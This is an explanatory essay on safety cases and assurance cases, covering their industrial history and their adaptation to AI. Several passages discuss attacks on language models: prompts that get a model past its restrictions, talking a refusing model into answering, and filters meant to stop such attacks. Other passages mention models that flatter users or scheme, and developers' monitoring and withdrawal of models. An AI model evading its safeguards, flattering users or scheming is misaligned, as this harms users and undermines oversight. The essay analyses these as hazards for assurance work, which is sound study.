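# Safety cases and ethical assurance cases in the regulation of AI systems

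## What a safety case is and the kind of regulation it serves

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the argument, and a regulator or other independent reader looks for flaws in it. British operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for AI systems, especially language models.

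A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The property might be security or reliability; in a safety case, it is acceptable safety. An ethical assurance case has the same form, but the property is that using the system is ethically acceptable. The argument must therefore cover who benefits, who bears the risk, whose choices the system limits and whether all this is fair.

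Most later definitions of a safety case follow the one in the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for military equipment, Defence Standard 00-56. The ministry's guide for its project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats that definition, describing a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show in a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" way that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition to AI and divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The argument explains how the evidence, such as test reports, supports the objective, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The objective must be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, so it does not suffice to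 show that the designers followed a standard or ran the best available tests. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise.

### Hazard, risk and the duty holder

A public swimming pool can illustrate the vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the deep end. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The deep end is always the same hazard, but the risk of drowning is higher during a school visit than during training for club swimmers. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Even with lifeguards, depth markings and a rope across the middle, there is a small chance that somebody hits their head and goes under unseen. The duty holder is the organisation legally or formally responsible for showing that the system is safe. Here that is the council or company that runs the pool, not the inspector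 or the firm that sold the rope.

The pool example also shows how a safety case differs from an ethical assurance case. Suppose the management turns away children under eight who come without an adult. In a safety case, the rule counts as an improvement because it lowers the chance of a drowning. Anyone writing an ethical assurance case would also have to consider the children whose parents work on Saturdays, and then either justify excluding them or change the rule.

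According to the Ministry of Defence, taking advice and complying with a regulator's regime are evidence of good practice, but they do not transfer a project's safety responsibilities from the duty holder to the adviser or the regulator. The ministry's guide also accepts "not safe enough" as a legitimate conclusion for a safety case, and the duty holder then decides whether to use the equipment anyway. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, senior officers decide whether to accept it and must record their reasons for doing so in writing, for instance overriding military necessity.

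### Checklists and goals

In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, used two older accidents to explain two ways of regulating safety. At Hartley Colliery in Northumberland in 1862, the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. In 1974 a badly designed modification at a chemical plant in Flixborough failed, several tonnes of a flammable chemical escaped, and the explosion killed 28 people. A rule about that particular modification would have done little good, since major accidents tend to result from several factors coinciding and seldom recur in the same form. After Flixborough, and after a toxic release at Seveso in Italy had led to a European directive, British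 regulations of 1984 instead required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to write a safety case showing that they had identified what could go wrong on their own site and had it under control.

The colliery law is a prescriptive rule. The lawmaker picks the measure, and an inspector with a checklist can see whether the mine has it. The 1984 regulations are goal-based, meaning that they state the result and leave the duty holder to show how it achieves that result. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, compares two British provisions that differ in this way. A 1965 regulation forbade the use of a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A provision of the Factories Act 1961 says that every dangerous part of machinery "shall be securely fenced", and leaves the factory owner to work out which parts are dangerous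 and how to fence them.

Cullen acknowledged that prescriptive rules have advantages. Specific wording lets people know what the law requires, and it makes breaches easier to detect and to prosecute consistently. Wilkinson notes that many people credited the power press rules, together with effective enforcement by the factory inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. He doubts that anyone did the research to prove it and thinks the rules would have achieved less without an active regulator. Detailed rules also have drawbacks, since they go out of date, become rigid and complicated, and never cover every contingency. Cullen thought the more fundamental problem was that they can weaken the duty holder's own sense of responsibility. An operator who has complied with every rule may stop asking what else could go wrong. Cullen borrowed an example from a polemic against American over-regulation,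 according to which there were at one point 140 federal rules on wooden ladders, including one on the grain of the wood.

Cullen thought a regulator could combine prescriptive rules with rules that let companies choose their own remedies. The obligation to write a safety case is itself prescriptive about process, since it fixes how a company must look for hazards but leaves the remedies open. Some measures are so clearly necessary that the law may as well name them. After Piper Alpha, operators had to fit emergency shutdown valves in specified places, regardless of what they wrote in their safety cases.

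A goal-based regime is still strict. Once an offshore regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in it. Under this arrangement, which Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions", the company writes the rules and a court can then hold the company to them.

Goal-based regulation determines who writes the argument, but not how much argument the regulator demands. Under risk-based regulation, the regulator demands more as the likelihood and severity of the harm increase. The Ministry of Defence accordingly expects anything from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive documentation behind a nuclear licence. In British law as Cullen described it in 1996, the requirements rose roughly in four steps. Every employer had to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks. A manufacturer who handled dangerous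 substances had to submit a safety case, which the regulator did not formally accept but could send back until it was satisfied. An offshore operator could not lawfully start work until the regulator had accepted the case. A nuclear operator needed a licence, which the regulator could revoke.

Licensing, the strictest form of regulation, burdens everyone involved. The licensing body has to invest heavily in expertise, and the committee of experts that advised the government after Flixborough feared that strongly interventionist licensing would shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. Cullen thought that licensing made sense only where the hazard, "or at any rate the perceived hazard", is so great that nothing else will do. He thus acknowledged that public fear as well as measured risk decides how much proof a society asks for.

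### From reactors to high-rise buildings

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated earlier legislation, required a licence for every nuclear plant. The conditions of that licence require a safety case. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the licence holder must produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety and have arrangements for reviewing its cases periodically.

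The offshore oil industry adopted none of this until a disaster forced it to. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental ran, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. According to the government's summary of Cullen's findings in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, failures of communication and weak management lay behind the explosion. Inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, and the government had prosecuted Occidental for some of them, but the system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. There were also too few inspectors for the number of installations. An opposition spokesman, Frank Dobson, said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, answered that the number of inspectors had doubled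 since 1980, to 60.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should formally assess its installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case, covering the company's management of safety, its controls on major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. The government accepted it. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator that enforced them. Hudson, an HSE official, adds in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that operating an installation without an approved case would be an offence from the end of November 1995. A revised version replaced these regulations in 2006 and kept the central requirement.

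Wilkinson describes an operator that, anticipating the regulations, reconsidered where its crew slept. It built a separate support structure for a new accommodation block and joined it to the main complex by a 70-metre bridge. The operator based that length on its own prediction of what would happen if a riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas up from the seabed, failed. A general regulation would probably not have specified the same length for that platform. It is much harder to establish whether safety case regimes have reduced accidents overall than to establish a single improvement of this kind.

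Railways followed in 1994. In January 2005 the Ministry of Defence stopped requiring its suppliers to follow specific processes and instead asked them to justify their systems with safety cases. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, credits this change with greater flexibility. Feakins and colleagues also list health care, high-rise buildings and cars that rely on machine learning as areas where safety cases are used.

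### Why the method reached AI

By the time AI researchers took an interest in safety cases, industries where a rulebook alone had proved inadequate had long been using them. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argue that frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are in a similar position. If a regulator prescribes a particular safety test or training technique for today's models, the next generation may need a different one, and rules are so slow to amend that the old practice stays locked in. Defenders of the offshore safety regime had made the same point about their own industry. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson argues that rulemaking "could never have kept up" with changes in technology and would have stifled new safety measures.

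The other main reason is that AI expertise sits mostly in the companies that build the models. They learn about new systems earlier than any government and have some know-how that they could not easily write down even if a law required it. It is therefore more efficient to make developers find adequate safety practices and defend them than to have officials guess. Buhl and colleagues also point out that the work is costly but would fall on few firms, because only a handful of well-resourced companies build frontier models. They are unsure how long that will last.

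They do not claim that safety cases are better than specific rules in every respect. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the regulator reviewed it properly. Review depends on judgement, so a weak case may pass, or two similar cases may be judged differently. A regulator that relies on companies to explain good practice may develop less expertise of its own and leave more room for favours.

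The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of how this has gone. They take the main reason for using safety cases on AI to be that the method has served other dangerous industries, which holds only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name. They say much of the work on frontier AI starts once a model is finished and argues that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test too, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of a long series of design decisions, and testing is one step among many. The criticism seems a fair description of the early papers, though it leaves open whether developers know which design decisions would make a language model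 safe.

A language model's use is less fixed than an oil platform's. A platform extracts and processes oil and gas in one place with a known crew, whereas a developer may offer a language model to anyone who opens an account, and the same model will draft a letter, write software and answer a question about medicines. The Ministry of Defence lists new activities, a changed role and use beyond the original design among the events that should reopen a safety case, and users of a language model cause such events every day. Buhl and colleagues respond by defining the setting broadly, in terms of who can reach the model and by what means, but the safety argument then has to cover uses that nobody has listed.

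Engineers also know how a platform can fail. Gas explodes, structures collapse, risers rupture, and physics gives a fair idea of how far the flames will reach, which is how an operator can arrive at 70 metres. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a language model. Buhl and colleagues write that frontier models are "not mechanistically understood", meaning that even their developers cannot trace in detail how the parts produce the behaviour, and new capabilities or risks may appear after release. This weakens the argument from knowledge, because developers know more than regulators but may not know enough. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is not yet a reliable way to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities.

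Finally, a platform's design is fairly stable, though changes to it can be dangerous. Wilkinson describes a platform from the 1970s that had an extra pipeline added. While preparing the safety case, its operator found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. But such changes have to be installed, and they appear on drawings. A language model can become more capable without itself changing, because users find better ways of prompting it or programmers connect it to better tools. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sketch of a safety case for a current model, which includes a margin for one year of expected gains from prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Once the system outgrows those margins, the developer has to write a new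 case.

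## How the argument is built: claims, reasoning and evidence

In this invented example, with invented figures, a health service wants to offer its patients a triage assistant, a language model that tells them whether they need a doctor. It would handle 1,000,000 consultations a year, and in 50,000 of them the patient would be seriously ill. The worst thing it could do is tell someone with early meningitis to rest and drink plenty of water, so one branch of its safety case has to argue that it does not wrongly reassure seriously ill patients. If it wrongly reassured one in a hundred of them, that would be 500 people a year. The safety case also needs other branches, because an assistant that sent everyone to a doctor would satisfy this one but be useless.

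### From the top claim to the evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim, a true-or-false statement that the rest of the case has to support. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a page of the Ministry of Defence's safety guidance on ASEMS Online, recommends naming the operating conditions in the claim, because "acceptably safe" means little until the reader knows where the system will be used and for what purpose.

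Context states those conditions and defines the claim's terms. In the invented example, the patients are adults who type in English into the health service's app, and "seriously ill" means needing to see a doctor within 24 hours. Taken literally, "does not" would mean that a single mistake among 50,000 patients refutes the claim, so the context also refers to a limit on mistakes that the health service has accepted.

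An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unproved. The triage case assumes that a patient's symptoms at the time of the consultation are enough to show whether a doctor is needed. A reader who knows that appendicitis often begins as a vague stomach ache can object to this assumption because the author wrote it down.

The strategy explains how smaller claims add up to the larger one. Here it follows a consultation from start to finish. A seriously ill patient can come away reassured because the assistant never learned of an important symptom, because it learned of the symptom and misjudged it, or because it judged correctly and the patient misread the advice. Each possibility gives a sub-claim, and each sub-claim needs evidence:

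- Top claim: The assistant does not wrongly reassure seriously ill patients.
  - Context: Adults using the app in English; "seriously ill" as defined above; the accepted limit on mistakes.
  - Assumption: Symptoms at the time of the consultation are enough to show that a doctor is needed.
  - Strategy: Argue over the three points in a consultation where false reassurance can arise.
    - Sub-claim: The assistant finds out the symptoms on which the decision depends.
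      - Evidence: Doctors' review of 2,000 transcripts from a supervised trial.
    - Sub-claim: Given those symptoms, the assistant advises the patient to see a doctor.
      - Evidence: Results on 5,000 test consultations, written from the records of patients whose diagnosis is known.
    - Sub-claim: Patients understand that they should see a doctor.
      - Evidence: A study in which 400 people read the assistant's advice and wrote down what they would do next.

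ASEMS Online ranks the ways of arguing from evidence to a claim, with formal proof or repeatable measurement first, followed by statistical analysis, independent review and, last, indirect grounds such as staff competence. The triage case supports its first sub-claim with a review by doctors and its second with a statistical argument. The review counts as independent only if the doctors do not work for the developer. The case has no formal proof, because nobody can prove how a language model will answer every patient.

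The same guidance advises project teams to draw the tree early, when much of it still rests on assumptions, and to replace the assumptions with evidence as testing goes on. If a test contradicts a claim, the tree shows which part of the argument needs revision.

### Two ways of drawing it

Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN's main rival is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Both notations represent the same parts of an argument.

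| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim or sub-claim | Goal, a rectangle | Claim |
| Context | A separate box attached to the goal or strategy | Text inside the claim |
| Assumption | An oval marked A | A claim left without support |
| Reasoning step | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument |
| Why the reasoning step is sound | Justification, an oval marked J | Side-claim |
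| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Evidence |

In GSN, drawing two sub-goals beneath a goal is a claim that the goal is true if both sub-goals are. The strategy between the goal and its sub-goals only describes this inference. A context box or an assumption applies to everything below it, so if the triage assumption about symptoms is false, the whole branch is in doubt. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. GSN therefore makes a case's conditions and admitted gaps easy to see.

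The standard also requires a goal to be a full sentence that can be true or false, and a solution to be a noun phrase, because a solution only refers to evidence such as a report. For example, "Results on 5,000 test consultations" is a proper solution, but "The tests show that the assistant is accurate" is a claim and belongs in a goal, where a reader can dispute it.

CAE has fewer symbols. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose it for their template, which argues that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, because they wanted readers new to such diagrams to be able to follow. The price is that context disappears into the text of the claim. What CAE shows better is the kind of reasoning at each step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, list five "blocks", or standard steps, which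 came out of an analysis of real safety cases. The triage case can use all of them:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the strategy above does.
- Concretion makes a vague term precise, as when "seriously ill" becomes "needing to see a doctor within 24 hours".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent that is easier to test. The developer tests written consultations in place of real ones.
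- Calculation or proof derives a value, such as the 500 patients a year at an error rate of 1%.
- Evidence incorporation places a piece of evidence directly beneath the claim it supports.

A side-claim states what must be true for a step in the argument to work. The side-claim for the decomposition is that the three sub-claims cover every route to false reassurance. The side-claim for the substitution is that the test consultations resemble real ones. This is easy to doubt, because someone writing them from hospital records will tend to write "crushing chest pain spreading to the left arm" where the patient may have typed "bit of indigestion since lunch".

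According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), GSN has modules, which are self-contained pieces of argument that an author can link together, but CAE does not. Modules would help a developer whose clinical, security and software teams each write part of a large case.

Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC says of its own. ASEMS Online warns that a badly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that readers find it easier to check what is in a tree than to notice what is missing. The triage tree has such a gap. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a patient to see a doctor, but then agrees when the patient replies that it is probably just stress. The test consultations would miss this if each ended with the assistant's first piece of advice.

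### Kinds of claim, argument and evidence

A notation specifies how to set out a claim, but the writer must still decide what sort of claim to make. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, and turned the result into reusable templates. Each template combines a claim pattern, an argument structure and suitable families of evidence, so someone writing a new case only has to fill in the particulars.

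They distinguish three types of claim. Assertion-based claims state that the system is safe, either outright or relative to something else. Constraint-based claims state that it is safe within certain limits. Capability-based claims state that it is safe because it cannot do certain things.

| Type of claim | Example from Lee and colleagues, shortened | What the template places beneath it |
|---|---|---|
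| Assertion, absolute | System X is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved companies | Narrower sub-claims, for instance on data, model and governance |
| Assertion, marginal | System X is at least as safe as the previous version | A comparison with a named baseline, using benchmark results |
| Constraint | System X is safe with text from internal sources, used by authorised staff | Evidence that something enforces the limits |
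| Capability | System X cannot connect to external databases or the internet | Inspection of the mechanism, and attempts to defeat it |

For the hypothetical triage assistant, a marginal claim might be that it misses no more cases of serious illness than the telephone line it replaces. A constraint claim might be that it is safe for adults and hands over to a nurse when a parent asks about a baby. A capability claim might be that it cannot issue prescriptions. This is the easiest of the three to support, because an engineer can check that the assistant has no connection to the prescribing system.

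Lee and colleagues' capability type also includes models that refuse harmful requests because of their training. But a model that refuses to name a lethal dose still has the information, and somebody may talk it into answering. An author who uses the template should therefore say whether the case relies on evidence that the model lacks knowledge or evidence that it withholds knowledge.

The taxonomy sorts arguments by the work they do:

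- Demonstrative arguments show that several layers of protection together meet the safety criteria.
- Comparative arguments show that the system does no worse than a baseline.
- Risk-based arguments set an estimated risk against a limit.
- Causal arguments explain an observed failure and show that a repair removed its cause.
- Capability-oriented arguments show that barriers, or the model's own limits, prevent the harm.
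- Normative arguments appeal to compliance with a recognised standard.

The example given for the last kind is that the system adheres to the developer's safety framework, and no system following this framework poses unacceptable risks. The argument depends on the second claim, so Buhl and colleagues want developers who argue from their own safety framework to justify that framework too.

Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven categories, which are not meant to be exclusive, and some arguments appear in two. The triage case already has expert judgement and empirical evidence from testing and user studies. Its author could add comparative benchmarks, a statistical model of the remaining risk, and operational records once the assistant is in use. The other two are formal verification, which might prove that a software barrier around the model holds, and mechanistic evidence, which comes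 from attempts to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

The marginal template has been applied to a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Since nobody knows the correct score of a bid, the claim is only that a person and the model together do at least as well as two people. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and pairs of a person and the model 2.8%, a difference of less than one bid. Consistency is also only a proxy for quality, because two reviewers can agree on a bad decision.

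The acceptance threshold was 5%, but the argument is unclear about what is being tested. Its symbol for that quantity first stands for the difference between the two kinds of pair and later for the 2.8% itself. If the 5% limits the difference, a person and the model could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass. A reader can catch this because the template requires a stated baseline and threshold. In the studies they reviewed, Lee and colleagues found many "no worse than" claims that left the threshold undefined or did not say whether anyone had assured the baseline. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

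### Evidence with no reasoning to connect it

Developers can easily place evidence under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Suppose the triage assistant's developer reports that the model scored 92% in a medical examination, and attaches this directly to the claim about seriously ill patients. The unstated reasoning is that a model that passes the examination will advise patients correctly. Writing this out makes the weakness easy to see, because an exam question states the relevant symptoms and often lists the possible answers, and a patient does neither. ASEMS Online warns against leaving out the reasoning, and gives the example of a goal of "defence in depth" that rests on "system design validation".

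Feakins and colleagues say that the template by Goemans and colleagues contains such a fault. The template divides the risk of cyberattacks into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, a developer can list the likely scenarios and test whether the model helps with them. A developer cannot list novel attacks in advance, so for these the template relies on three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline quickly. According to Feakins and colleagues, the claim about novel attacks is "supported by evidence instead of arguments", which misses a core aspect of the notation.

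As a point about notation, this is wrong or at least too strict. Adelard calls the argument element of CAE optional and permits a direct link wherever the step is straightforward or the audience understands it well. GSN goes further, because a strategy can lead only to goals. Evidence therefore always attaches directly to a goal, and the link represents an assertion that the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues' own GSN example also places evidence directly under its lower goals. The CAE blocks give their view somewhat more support, since placing evidence is treated there as a reasoning step that may need a side-claim.

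Adelard's condition that the step be straightforward is the better test, and the template fails it. All three pieces of evidence concern what a developer does once something has started to go wrong. To conclude that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, a reader also has to believe that the developer would notice such an attack before the harm became unacceptable and would then actually withdraw the model. The diagram has no place for these claims. The template offers evidence on monitoring and on the withdrawal procedure, but none that the response would be fast enough.

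Goemans and colleagues were aware of the difficulty. They explain why monitoring has to take the place of testing, which supplies some of the reasoning. They also list two defeaters (reasons for doubt), which are that harm may spread faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model. Both cast doubt on the missing claims. They also note that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because others can copy it. Feakins and colleagues are therefore right that this claim needs more argument, though the reason is the large gap between the claim and its evidence. Where that gap is small, linking a claim directly to its evidence is acceptable.

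### Two early cases about attacks on a model

The top claim in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) is that a system built on a language model withstands attacks. The team, from fortiss in Munich and IBM Research Europe, drew on the European Union's AI Act, in which one article requires protection against such attacks and another requires providers to report serious incidents. They define an attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, so a curious or careless user can also be an attacker.

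They drew two cases in GSN, one for a model that works with code and one for a model that works with ordinary language. The code case covers the programming contexts in which the model might fail. Its evidence includes tests that a program behaves the same after the model translates it into another programming language, and software libraries that check the translated code for known weaknesses. The language case divides attacks into those people write by hand, such as prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions, and those a program generates automatically. Against the automatic attacks, it relies on a filter for improbable-looking text and another that rephrases suspicious inputs before the model receives them.

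The cases differ because the harm happens at different points. Insulting text can hurt whoever reads it, while insecure code does damage only if somebody runs it, and a programmer can test it first. A developer who sold one model for both purposes would need both arguments.

Each case also contains counter-goals, which are objections included in the diagram. In the code case, these include the possibility that an attacker will exploit switches between contexts or find complicated situations that the protective measures do not cover. The team expects some attacks to succeed and judges a case by how well the developer deals with them, which means adding new attacks to the diagram and reconsidering the defences against them. This is more candid than a diagram in which every branch ends in a favourable test report. However, the cases are illustrations, and they name filters and tests without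 giving the number of attacks these stop. A filter is a safety measure, so the author still needs evidence that it works. The cases also do not show how much protection would satisfy the AI Act.

Momcilovic and colleagues limit their argument to models that receive no further training, and leave open whether blocking a legitimate question counts as an incident. For the hypothetical triage assistant, it would have to count. If a patient writes that she has swallowed a whole packet of painkillers, a filter may classify her message as a request for dangerous information and block it, leaving her without advice.

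## Choosing what to prove: hazards and the level of acceptable risk

To judge whether a filter that stops most attacks on a language model is good enough, somebody must first decide which harms matter and how much of each is acceptable. These two decisions determine the top claim of a safety case. Engineers make the first by identifying hazards. The second takes the form of an acceptance criterion, a rule that separates the risks a duty holder may take from those it may not.

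### From the system to its hazards

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers usually start by defining the system and where it will operate. They then list its hazards and hazardous events, which are events that can cause harm. For the swimming pool, the hazards would include the deep end, the wet floor and the chemicals in the plant room. One hazardous event would be a delivery driver pumping acid into the tank that holds the chlorine solution.

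Next, the engineers trace how each event could hurt somebody. The two liquids react and give off chlorine gas, the ventilation draws the gas into the hall, and the swimmers breathe it in. Once the engineers have written down this chain, they can estimate how likely it is and how bad the result would be.

The engineers choose measures only after that, and they first try to eliminate the hazard. The pool could switch to a treatment that needs no acid. If that is impossible, differently shaped couplings on the two tanks make the mistake less likely, and a gas alarm makes it less harmful. The duty holder decides whether to accept the residual risk. The engineers record each hazard and their response to it in a hazard log, and they repeat the steps whenever the system changes.

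Feakins and colleagues apply this to a language model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The model gets this knowledge from its training text, and there is too much text to remove every trace, so the developer cannot eliminate the hazard. The developer can train the model to refuse by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds further training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. But rewarding highly rated answers also tends to make a model flatter its users, which Feakins and colleagues list as a risk that the duty holder may then choose to accept. The duty holder can accept this new hazard knowingly only if the log includes it.

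A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer struggles at the first step. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider the objection that such models, like electricity, have too many uses for anyone to foresee the consequences. They think this concern is valid and suggest that developers start with a few key scenarios, since no one can identify every pathway to harm. There are also few past incidents to learn from. Companies know their models best, but governments know more about who wants to build weapons and where a country is vulnerable.

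AI developers therefore tend to start from what a model can do and ask what is the worst that could follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
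- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A short list gives testers specific hazards to work on. However, the second criterion can exclude a hazard because it is hard to study. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. That is a reason for governments to run a different kind of test, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

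### Which harms belong in the case

Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper helped bring safety cases to AI, limit them to catastrophes. Their definition of catastrophe, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". OpenAI sets its threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two definitions roughly agree on deaths but differ about a hundredfold on money. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe for Clymer and colleagues but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

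OpenAI justifies the high bar by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and says it handles lesser harms by other means. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, leaving them to rules on political use of its products and investigations of misuse. Koessler and colleagues also argue for a narrow scope, on the grounds that a developer cannot answer for everything people do with a general tool. They think a limit on the tool's risks makes most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable.

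Feakins and colleagues consider safety cases limited to catastrophe too narrow. Safety engineers have always dealt with physical and environmental harm and increasingly consider psychological harm too. Such cases would omit the harm done by a model that flatters its users, which can reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically. Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a wrongly specified goal counts as a hazardous event only when it could cost billions of dollars, when deaths are foreseeable, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming.

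Their definitions partly resolve this, because they make severity a property of the risk and not of the hazard. A cut-off at thousands of deaths only selects the risks that the case will discuss, which is consistent but narrow. The better argument for including smaller harms is that they are evidence about larger ones. A wrongly specified goal will often cause minor trouble before it causes major trouble, and Koessler and colleagues want companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm because there is so little other evidence for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Flattery, for example, may be an early sign that training rewards the wrong thing. The developer also cannot simply leave flattery to the companies that build products on its model, because they did not train the model.

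A developer can still write a safety case about catastrophe alone, provided that the top claim is limited to catastrophe. "The model is acceptably safe" is too broad for a case that covers only weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. A regulator could also ask the developer to list the harms it left out and explain where it addresses each one. Bias is a matter of fairness as well as harm, and an ethical assurance case has more room to address it.

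### Three ways of saying "safe enough"

An absolute threshold sets a limit on risk regardless of the alternatives. In American aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A company that commits to a figure in advance cannot decide what is tolerable after seeing its risk estimate. If the figure is in expected deaths, the company can also compare a biological risk with a cyber risk and spend its safety budget accordingly.

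A company that must keep risk below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate of it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

The total risk allowed also depends on what the limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old ones. If a limit applies to each kind of risk separately, a developer can take on ten times the risk by splitting cyberattacks into ten kinds.

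A low estimate of risk is not always enough to make the risk acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the annual risk of dying from domestic gas in the late 1990s at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk to save the cost of a simple safety check.

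The second way is to show that the system is no worse than what it replaces. This needs no agreed figure for acceptable risk. A developer can often test the old and new arrangements on the same cases, as in the government pilot on scoring bids. American nuclear regulators reasoned similarly in 1983, when they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way of generating electricity.

The comparison can mislead. The old arrangement may have been poor. Even with the same error rate, a new system does more harm if it is cheaper and many more people use it. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a 5% deterioration each time, the tenth update can be 63% worse than the original. Much of what people do with a frontier model doesn't replace any particular arrangement, so there is nothing to compare it with.

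For misuse, developers often prefer a third criterion, that the model adds no significant risk beyond what other tools already pose. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails before language models existed, so it would be odd to blame a model for all such emails. Koessler and colleagues call the added risk marginal risk and insist on measuring it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

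It is difficult to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. The baseline could be the world without AI, the world with today's models, or the world with the models that competitors will soon release. If every company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can excuse its own carelessness by pointing to the others.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biological weapons, so that each release does not raise it for the next. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A separate, looser clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and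 stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI can still lower its safeguards as the least careful developer lowers its own.

### ALARP, with numbers

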